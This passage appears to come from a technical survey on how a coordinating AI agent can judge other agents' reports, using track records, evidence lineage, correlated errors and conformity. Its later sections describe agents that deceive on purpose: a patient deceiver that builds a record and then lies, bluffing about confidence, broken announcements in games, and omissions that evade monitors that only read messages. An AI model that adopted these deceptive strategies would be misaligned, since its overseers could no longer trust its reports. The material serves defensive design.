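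The method also makes misplaced trust more harmful. When the researchers reversed the agents' reliability, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 98.9% to 65.6% on general knowledge, while GPT-5-mini fell only from 90.0% to 83.3%. When all four agents were wrong about science, Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.5% without a profile and 50.0% with one. With a profile, it scored 70.0% when it also worked out its own answer separately. A coordinator should likewise consult the record and form its own view from the evidence it has.

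Real reporters are harder to tell apart than agents that are always right or always wrong. Five correct reports in a row are only 1.8 times as likely from an agent that is right 90% of the time as from one that is right 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two takes many reports, and a program can keep count of which were right and wrong more dependably than a model can by rereading old messages.

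Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, divided the work in this way. Five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row, while one secretly tried to prevent agreement. After each negotiation, the agents counted events such as kept commitments and unexplained reversals, and a program applied the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the main experiments, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in about 90–95% of assessments. When the models chose their own criteria, the figure was 98% for one model but as low as 75% for another. (The scores alone barely changed the outcomes until the researchers told the agents how to use them.)

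The scores ranked the agents well but were poor probabilities. The saboteur's score stayed at 42–51%, close to the 50% given to a complete stranger, because the agents recorded little evidence against it.

### Deciding which past reports were right

Keeping a record of reliability requires determining whether each past report was right. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the models did this themselves and struggled when the questions were hard. On science questions, the small Qwen models identified the reliable agent only 40–53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models did so 85–93% of the time.

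Feng and colleagues update their records only from outside feedback, never from the coordinating model's own verdict. Otherwise, a coordinator that believed every report would record every reporter as perfect. A test log can immediately settle whether tests passed, but confirming the cause of an intermittent bug may take weeks, so records of reliability on such diagnoses will grow more slowly.

Imperfect checking tends to make bad reporters look more reliable than they are. If an agent were right 90% of the time, a record built with the simpler of Yang and colleagues' two automated checks would also show 90%, because missed errors and false alarms would happen to cancel out. If the agent were right only half the time, the record would show 68% with that check and 55% with FaithDetector, the better one.

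The choice of which reports to check can also distort the record. If the coordinator checked only reports with a suspiciously short test run, the record would show 75%, as in the earlier example, even though 90% of all the reports were true. The record would be too high if the coordinator recorded a failure only when a merged fix broke something. If half of the false reports never came to light, it would show 95%.

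A random sample avoids both problems. The coordinator can still check suspicious reports more often, as long as it gives those results proportionally less weight. The result of a check that had a one-in-ten chance of happening should count ten times as much as the result of one that was certain. The coordinator should also occasionally sample agents it has stopped relying on, because otherwise a bad record can never improve.

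### Keeping the record attached to the right agent

The model behind an agent can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days, without changing the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using a label OpenAI supplies to identify the system's configuration. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, referred to a stable enough configuration. Many such changes may affect only the servers and not reliability, but the user can't tell from the name.

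Users can test for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how to detect even one step of further training from the probabilities that a model assigns to words, although only some services reveal these. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops low-cost tests for users who can only send queries. After detecting a change, the coordinator could keep a fifth of each count rather than wipe the record, because a change doesn't show that an agent's reports have become less reliable. With a 90% base rate and C = 2, the coding agent's estimated reliability would stay at 90%, but its next failure would lower the estimate to 77%, compared with 86% if the coordinator had kept the full counts.

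An agent from outside the builder's organization might also escape a bad record by taking a new name. Jøsang and Ismail recognized this problem but left it unsolved, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that it matters more now that software can create and run many identities automatically. If every newcomer starts with an estimated reliability of 90%, an agent whose estimate has fallen to 40% gains by changing its name. A lower starting estimate reduces that incentive but also penalizes honest newcomers.

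Fake identities can also create good records. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents, on three blockchains. It flagged 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake identities. On two of the blockchains, more than three-quarters of the rated agents had no valid ratings left once those reviewers' ratings were removed. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person or organization, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. Until that happens, a coordinator should give much more weight to results it has checked itself than to public ratings.

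Agents inside a builder's own team are short-lived. The coding agent in today's session may be a fresh copy with no connection to yesterday's, so a record for each copy would never grow. It makes more sense to keep one record for each combination of model, instructions, tools and kind of claim.

The coordinator may also start each session with an empty context and lose what it learned about its reporters. The builder should save the record in a file that the reporters can't edit. The file should contain the counts as well as the estimate, because an estimate of 90% based on ten results should change much more after a failure than one based on a thousand.

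### Testing the record

To test the estimates, the builder saves each one before anyone checks the report, then groups reports with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with the share of its reports that proved true. The table shows invented results for 1,000 randomly chosen reports from several agents.

| Estimate | Reports | Average estimate | Proved true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
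| Below 70% | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 82% | 76% | 6 points |
| Above 90% | 600 | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of reports, is 2.7 points. Although this average is small, the largest gap is in the group that contains the 83% threshold for merging, so the coordinator is probably merging some fixes it should reject. With 300 reports, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 6 points. The 3-point gap in the smallest group could easily be chance.

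Small gaps between predicted and actual accuracy don't guarantee that a record is useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor can be well calibrated and still useless if it gives nearly the same figure every time. If 90% of reports are true, a coordinator could give every report a 90% chance of being true and show no gap, without distinguishing one reporter from another.

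The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability that a report is true and the outcome, which is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares a code reviewer that gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct with one that gives correct submissions a 95% chance and incorrect ones a 30% chance. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the first reviewer scores 0.21 and the second about 0.03.

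The same comparison can correct reporters' stated confidence. If the coding agent says it is "90% sure" and such claims are true 70% of the time, the coordinator should read "90%" as 70%. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that learns these corrections separately for each agent and field. But it learns them from a language model's ratings of the agent's answers, so any errors in those ratings carry over into the corrections. A coordinator that can check test logs should use the logged results instead.

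## Tracing several reports to their original evidence

A track record helps the coordinator judge one reporter. When several agents agree, the coordinator also needs to know whether each has its own evidence, because three agents that repeat one observation supply only one piece of evidence.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a crash is equally likely to come from the database or from somewhere else, and three agents each report that it comes from the database. Each agent's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. What the coordinator should believe depends on who investigated:

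three independent investigations: 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so 64:1 (98%)

one investigation and two relays: 1 × 4 = 4, so 4:1 (80%)

The two relaying agents would have sent the same message whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so their messages have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Double counting also distorts beliefs that start high. The coordinator gives "the fix passes all tests" odds of 9:1. If two other agents read that message and repeat it, the odds should stay at 9:1. A coordinator that multiplied the odds by 4 for each repetition would reach 144:1 and put the chance of a failing test at 0.7% instead of 10%.

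*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right both when one report copies the other and when they are independent, because the reports can be identical in the two cases. If two agents that are each right 80% of the time agree, the coordinator should be 80% confident if one copied the other and 94% confident if neither did. Since it requires 83% confidence before merging a fix, it should merge only if the reports are independent.

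Similar wording is a poor sign of copying. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by similarity. Changing how the reports presented their content changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of original sources changed it by 0.04. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) also finds that standard similarity measures score independent news reports of an event nearly as close to the original article as they score rewrites of that article. Newsrooms that require two sources for a story count independent sources rather than publications.

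### Reports that share a source without copying

Two agents can misread the same test log in different ways, so a second reading can correct the first, but neither can correct an error in the log. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of reports based on the same evidence when each is right 65% of the time. The table shows how many independent reports they are worth, and its last column applies the result to a claim that starts at even odds.

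| Correlation between reports' correctness | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three agreeing reports are worth | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

Copies of one model reading one document can be close to the bottom row. Bara had a small language model estimate companies' revenue from short, invented, slightly inaccurate memos. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the figure was 93%.

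A common formula gives the number of independent reports that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the reports' errors. In this experiment ρ was about 0.81, counting both the memo's inaccuracy and the model's tendency to repeat its own misreadings. The 32 estimates were therefore worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. A coordinator would gain little by asking more copies of the same agent to reread a log.

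### What a message should carry

To count evidence correctly, the coordinator needs each report's lineage, which is the path from the original observation, through any relays, to the report it receives. A message should name the original observer, the time of the observation and every relay, and should state whether the sender looked for itself. Three messages about the fix might carry these records:

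| Message | Original observer | Time | Relays | Did the sender look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: "the fix passes all tests" | Testing software, run 81 | 14:05 | None | Yes |
| Reviewing agent: "tests are green" | Testing software, run 81 | 14:05 | Coding agent | No |
| Release agent: "all tests confirmed" | Testing software, run 94 | 15:20 | None | Yes |

The coordinator has three messages but only two test runs. If the code changed at 14:30, only the second run is relevant. Even two runs on the same version are not fully independent, because they use the same tests and would miss the same bugs.

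*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) models such records on the study of hadith, the sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars attached to each saying the chain of people who had passed it on. They marked down chains with gaps, trusted no chain more than its weakest link, and gave extra credit to sayings that arrived through independent chains. They also examined each saying's content separately. In Raja's version for AI agents, each link records a time, the agent's version and a pointer to its logs. But the weakest link sets only an upper limit on a chain's reliability. If three relays each independently pass a message on intact 95% of the time, it survives all three about 86% of the time.

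*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a cautious rule for incomplete lineage, under which the coordinator counts two records as independent only if both have known original sources and those sources don't overlap. Records with missing lineage therefore never count as corroboration. Even this rule can be too generous because, as Bara points out, separate sources can share a cause that nobody recorded. For example, two test machines might have the same faulty setting.

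An agent can also be wrong about where its own evidence came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing authenticates the source. Having the software that runs the agents record the evidence's origin is safer, since it can log which agent ran the tests and which only read a message.

### How summaries and shared notes erase lineage

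Each time an agent summarizes a report, it may drop the source and keep the conclusion. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) passed claims through chains of five agents running on small open models and asked each agent for a "concise verified summary". The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claims, and no agent could verify them. After five summaries, 63% of the claims kept their meaning when one model wrote every summary, compared with 31% when five different models did. In the mixed-model chains, about 59% of the statements in the final summaries were unsupported additions.

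When messages also carried the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, 97% of claims kept their meaning in the same-model chains. The format may account for some of this improvement, since the agents had to return the claim in its own field, which encourages copying. The agents also damaged the record in 6–16% of outputs at each stage, which is another reason to have software carry it.

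Shared notes cause a similar problem. An agent may read "tests pass" in a project's notes and report it as though it had checked. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes agents that recorded projections in shared notes as if they were measurements, so later readers couldn't tell the two apart. An audit could later separate them only because the notes showed in detail where the results came from.

Reviewing the original material doesn't always help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumors more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests recording which passages support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) built a summarizer that ties every sentence to quoted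 passages. For statements with multiple sources, this raised the share of sources it credited from 38% to 64%. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists tracing individual claims through long chains of agents as an open problem.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents that examine separate evidence themselves can still make the same mistake because their models are alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, as did accurate models, even from different companies.

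Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would sometimes choose the same one. Matching errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

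Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula the three count as about 1.4 independent judges.

That figure describes how precisely the judges' votes measure an average. It isn't the number of likelihood ratios to multiply, so the strength of the evidence from their agreement has to be calculated separately. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 0.64% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong about 4.8% of the time, and their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 19, compared with 132 for independent judges and 11.5 for one judge alone.

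Choosing leading models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. Their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Adding them also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, though part of that gain may come from avoiding ties, which counted as errors. The three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so the group with the highest effective number of judges was not the most accurate.

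Forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research and because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the coding agent may miss the same bug for the same reason. A test run provides a different kind of evidence, so it is usually a better check than another reading of the code.

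### Agents that follow a majority

Agents also lose independence by seeing each other's answers. Suppose the second agent in the crash example copies the first half the time and investigates the other half. If the first agent's diagnosis is right, the second agrees 90% of the time, and if it is wrong, the second agrees 60% of the time. The second agent's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, instead of the 4 it would have if the agent always investigated.

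In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned first. Qu and colleagues' four small models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when a unanimous majority disagreed, so the rate depends on the models and the task.

Conformity also depends on group labels that have nothing to do with evidence. Averaged over three kinds of group, models conformed 16.7% of the time when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when the peers belonged to another. Even the arbitrary labels Blue and Green produced the effect. Most of it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

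In a classic experiment, one correct ally cut people's conformity to a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. The models didn't benefit in the same way. A correct ally from the majority's own group made no reliable difference, and when the majority shared the model's group but the ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. A builder therefore can't count on one dissenting agent to stop the others from going along with a wrong majority.

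Discussion can produce agreement without adding evidence. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of agents reached full consensus in 85–96% of cases, compared with 51% for matched human groups. Some of this agreement may be superficial, since *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. The coordinator should collect each agent's answer before any agent sees another's.

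### Whether models use what they know about sources

A model can recognize that two reports share a source and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a paper from a trial of a migraine drug. Asked which of two other papers came from a different trial, the model answered correctly all ten times. Asked in separate sessions to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the first trial as independent support all five times. It did the same with two other medical claims. On two later claims, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none.

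Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026, *What Counts as Evidence?*) tested this gap between recognizing the more reliable source and using that knowledge on 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which location the evidence better supported. They then swapped the two records and asked again. The history effect is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a given answer.

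The independence effect is the change when two reports come from separate observations instead of the same one. The researchers also varied the quality of the evidence, the time of the events and the order of the text. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

| Model | Identifies the better source | History effect | Independence effect | Text-order effect |
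|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |

All seven models could nearly always identify the better source, but they differed in how much this affected their choices. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time the records were swapped, while GPT-5.4's choices depended mostly on independence and little on the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet its choices never changed with the records. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on the order of the text, which is not evidence.

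GPT-6 Sol's independence effect of 0.7 points doesn't show that it ignores independence. In that test, the two sources had equally good or equally poor records, and changing the records from poor to good moved its choices by 94 points. A source that is right half the time on a two-way question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a second such source adds nothing. One that is right seven times in eight has a ratio of 7, which may be enough to decide the choice alone. Even a perfect reasoner could therefore show almost no independence effect. In a separate test that compared two messengers relaying the same observation with two relaying different observations, the effect was 42.3 points for GPT-6 Sol, 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 20.0 for Qwen3.8-27B.

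Zhang and colleagues stress that these questions have no single right answer while the evidence is unresolved. The effects measure influence, not correctness, so a history effect of 100 is not better than one of 6.3. When a trusted record settled the question, each of the seven models was right at least 96.8% of the time.

The researchers then tried to change how three Qwen models used the same evidence. They added irrelevant text of similar length, restated the relevant facts in prose, arranged those facts in a structured record, or added a rule to the record. The rule was to consider each source's history, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as corroboration. The table gives the effects across all 500 scenarios, in percentage points. Its last three rows come from the test with two messengers.

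| Effect and model | Original | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Structured record | Record and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| History, Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| History, Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| Separate observations, Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0 | 30.0 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Separate observations, Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
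| Separate observations, Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6 | 42.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models respond to the sources' histories, and the rule had an even bigger effect. Arranging the facts in a record added little. But restating the facts in prose made all three models less responsive to independence, and the structured record roughly restored the original effect in two of them. The rule increased that effect further, though in Qwen3.6-27B it ended up barely larger than with irrelevant text. A builder who gives the coordinator lineage records should therefore also give it a rule for using them, and test whether its choices change.

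The rule of using only the earliest report from each source has to fit the evidence. Shao and colleagues could measure correctness here because they gave models the exact error rates and the degree of dependence. Without the rule, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct probabilities, while Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports. Instructing Haiku to follow the rule made it more accurate when the later reports were copies, but less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which raised their typical error from near zero to about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent.

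Counting each source once works well for agents that only relay a report, but it is a bad rule when several agents each examined the source, because they could make different mistakes. If the lineage record shows which agents examined the source themselves, a short program can remove the relayed reports before the coordinator weighs the rest.

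## Reporters that mean to mislead

Track records and lineage work best when a reporter's errors are unrelated to how the coordinator will use the report. A reporter that means to mislead times its false reports for when the coordinator is likely to believe them and when the reporter gains most from being believed.

### What changes when false reports are deliberate

In the earlier example, a four-second test run counted against a report because short runs were three times as common with false reports as with true ones. That ratio applies to reports that are false by mistake. A deceptive agent that knows the coordinator watches for short runs can make its run last several minutes. If every false report came from such an agent, only true reports would come with short runs, so a short run would count in a report's favor.

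The base rate fails in a different way here, because a rare liar can do great harm while barely changing it. Suppose one coding agent in 100 is waiting to lie about an important fix and is otherwise as accurate as the rest. When an important fix arrives, the probability that "the fix passes all tests" is true is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%, hardly lower than before. But suppose a deliberate flaw takes 1,000 hours to repair, while an honest mistake still takes five. The expected loss from merging is then 0.099 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 10.5 hours, compared with 0.9 hours from doubting the report. The one lying agent in 100 accounts for 10 of those 10.5 hours.

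### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't in itself leave the sender worse off and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the two sides want different things. In every equilibrium of their model, where neither side could gain by changing only its own behavior, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more alike.

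*Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) notes for an MIT course, gives a version simple enough to apply to the coding agent. Suppose the agent knows what percentage of a job it has finished, and the coordinator starts out thinking every percentage equally likely. The coordinator wants an accurate estimate, but the agent wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the coordinator believed exact figures, an agent that had finished 50% would say 60%. The coordinator would learn to subtract 10, the agent would add another 10, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

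A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the agent can say only "under 30%" or "over 30%", and the coordinator takes these to mean 15% and 65%, the middle of each range. An agent that has finished 20% wants the coordinator to think 30%. It truthfully says "under 30%" because 15% is closer to that target than 65%, so lying would raise the estimate too far. The cut-off has to be 30% because an agent at exactly that point wants an estimate of 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%.

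The same reasoning gives the most the agent can credibly report for other amounts of exaggeration. The last column shows the coordinator's typical (root-mean-square) error.

| How much too high the agent wants the estimate | What it can credibly report | Coordinator's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact figure | 0 points |
| 5 points | Under 13%, 13–47%, or over 47% | 13 points |
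| 10 points | Under 30% or over 30% | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | Nothing | 29 points |

A yes-or-no decision leaves less room for compromise. If the coding agent wants the coordinator to merge whether or not the tests pass, it will say "the fix passes all tests" in both cases. The message then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change what the coordinator believes about the tests.

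A reporter that would mislead on one question may still answer a different one honestly. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Knowing the answer raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a coordinator could ask the coding agent which of two fixes is riskier, if the agent doesn't care which one the coordinator merges. Wolitzky doubts that this kind of honesty is robust, because even a slight preference between the two could determine the answer.

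*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. A coding agent that can only forward the testing software's own log is close to the verifiable disclosure end. Sending no log is also informative, because an agent with a passing log has every reason to send it.

### The patient deceiver

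An agent that will report again has a reputation to protect. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person benefits from building credibility by providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it.

A short calculation shows when. Suppose honesty earns the agent v in each round, and the coordinator will never use the agent again after catching it in a lie. Let δ (delta) be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is below 1 because the agent may be impatient and because the job may end. The future that a lie puts at risk is worth

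δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv ÷ (1 − δ)

A lie benefits the reporter if its one-time gain over honest reporting exceeds this amount. The threshold is v at δ = 0.5, 9v at δ = 0.9 and 99v at δ = 0.99. If the coordinator catches only half of such lies, each threshold halves.

With δ = 0.9, an agent could report honestly on hundreds of fixes where a lie would gain it up to 9v, and still lie about one where the gain is 10v. (If it expects a better opportunity later, it will wait for that instead.) Its record on the small fixes looks exactly like an honest agent's, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the agent will lie when it can gain 10v. A beta estimate of 95% from 200 minor fixes therefore applies only to minor fixes.

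The threshold falls to zero in two situations. An agent that knows this is its last report has no future benefits to lose by lying. An attacker who has taken control of an agent may gain nothing from its honest work except access, in which case v is zero and any gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. Gradually raising the stakes exposes impatient deceivers while their lies can still do little harm, but a patient one will pass every stage.

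### Bluffing about confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents. In its model, a user can do each task with some effort or pay an agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. It knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports high or low confidence. The user is unsure how honest and how able the agent is, and sees results only for delegated tasks.

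Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user expected honesty, the user would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report. The agent would then bluff, because it would lose nothing by doing so.

How often the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end that trust, it bluffs on every hard task only if it values today's fee more than the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. This is the patient deceiver's calculation with a single future round. A more patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs some of the time, and it bluffs more often when the user trusts it more. Trust makes confident reports less informative because it lets the agent blame its failures on luck.

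Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent, and told it the true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. A confident report from this model is therefore only weak evidence that the task is easy, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A report of low confidence is strong evidence that the task is hard, with a ratio of about 1/26. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its reputation was.

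The model still bluffed when it had to judge its own chances of answering multiple-choice math questions correctly. It overstated those chances by 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 in the game. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

In the two-round game, a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of the gain from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information. These figures show that a model that knows its chances may not report them, but because the rules rewarded bluffing, they don't show how often agents bluff in ordinary work.

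### How model agents mislead one another

Other experiments let agents mislead each other, but they count different things as deception. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents announced one move and then made another. Three leading models played six games, for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the other players and then made its move. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the switches were already in the agent's private plan.

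The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. A builder therefore can't measure a model's honesty on one job and assume it will carry over to a job with different incentives. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which led to payoff gaps of up to five points that lasted all ten rounds. A coordinator may likewise take "I will run the full tests" as a promise when the agent that wrote it does not.

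*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without formal announcements. The agents, running on GPT-5.4, gathered resources for a settlement and could write whatever they liked, or nothing. Their instructions didn't mention deception or strategy. Of the messages they sent, 28.65% were deceptive when all the agents had compatible goals, 21.65% when they competed, and 19.31% when their goals were mixed.

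Most of the deception among agents with shared goals was unplanned, so this result may contradict the theory of cheap talk less than it appears to. These agents had 4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one, while competing agents had about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. Invented claims also became two to seven times as common in late rounds, as the settlement's supplies ran down. Much of this deception seems more like giving a convenient answer under pressure than carrying out a scheme, and a coordinator should expect some of it even from agents with shared goals.

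When agents did plan to deceive, they mostly planned to withhold what they knew. Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, so a monitor that only reads messages would miss the deception in them.

Vagueness dominated in a third setting. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few secret impostors try to eliminate the other players without getting voted out. All the players ran on Llama 3.2, an old model. Another model sorted the deceptive statements into three kinds:

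- equivocation, or misleading vagueness that is technically true (91.2%)
- falsification, or stating something known to be false (2.2%)
- concealment, or leaving out relevant facts (0.7%)

The rest were unclassifiable. Equivocation increased as the group voted out more players, but no kind of deception reliably helped the impostors win.

The 0.7% for concealment is consistent with the finding about silence. Milkowski and Weninger classified statements, and the game asked every surviving player to speak at each meeting, so agents had little chance to deceive by saying nothing. Shi (2026) finds the same gap more widely in *The Structure of Deception*, where most of the 50 benchmarks surveyed concentrate on fabrication and few cover omission.

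In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure deception by what the listener ends up believing, which avoids the problem of classifying statements. In one of their dialogues, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and after every turn a model estimates the buyer's beliefs and compares them with the facts. This measure matched human judgments of deception better than the alternatives they tested. They report that eight models deceived in about 26% of turns even when the models' instructions seemed harmless. The measure doesn't require evidence of intent, so it treats an honest mistake and a lie the same if they mislead the buyer equally.

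These percentages can't be ranked against each other, but together they suggest that a coordinator should ask for specific claims it can check. Outright false statements are the easiest kind of deception to check, but in several of these settings they were not the main kind. If an agent reports that "the tests are looking good", the coordinator should ask how many of the 214 tests passed, how many failed and how many the agent skipped. An agent that wants to mislead must then give a number that the coordinator can check against the log.

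### Whether receivers notice a motive

*Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people are skilled at tracking informants' accuracy and that they develop this skill very early in childhood. But people also need to notice an informant's motives, because an expert with something to sell may be accurate and still mislead them.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models take that step. They used a model of a rational listener, who assumes that a speaker chooses what to say in order to increase

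λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit)

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about itself. If λ is low and the speaker earns a commission, a recommendation is weak evidence, because the speaker would have made it whether or not it was good advice.

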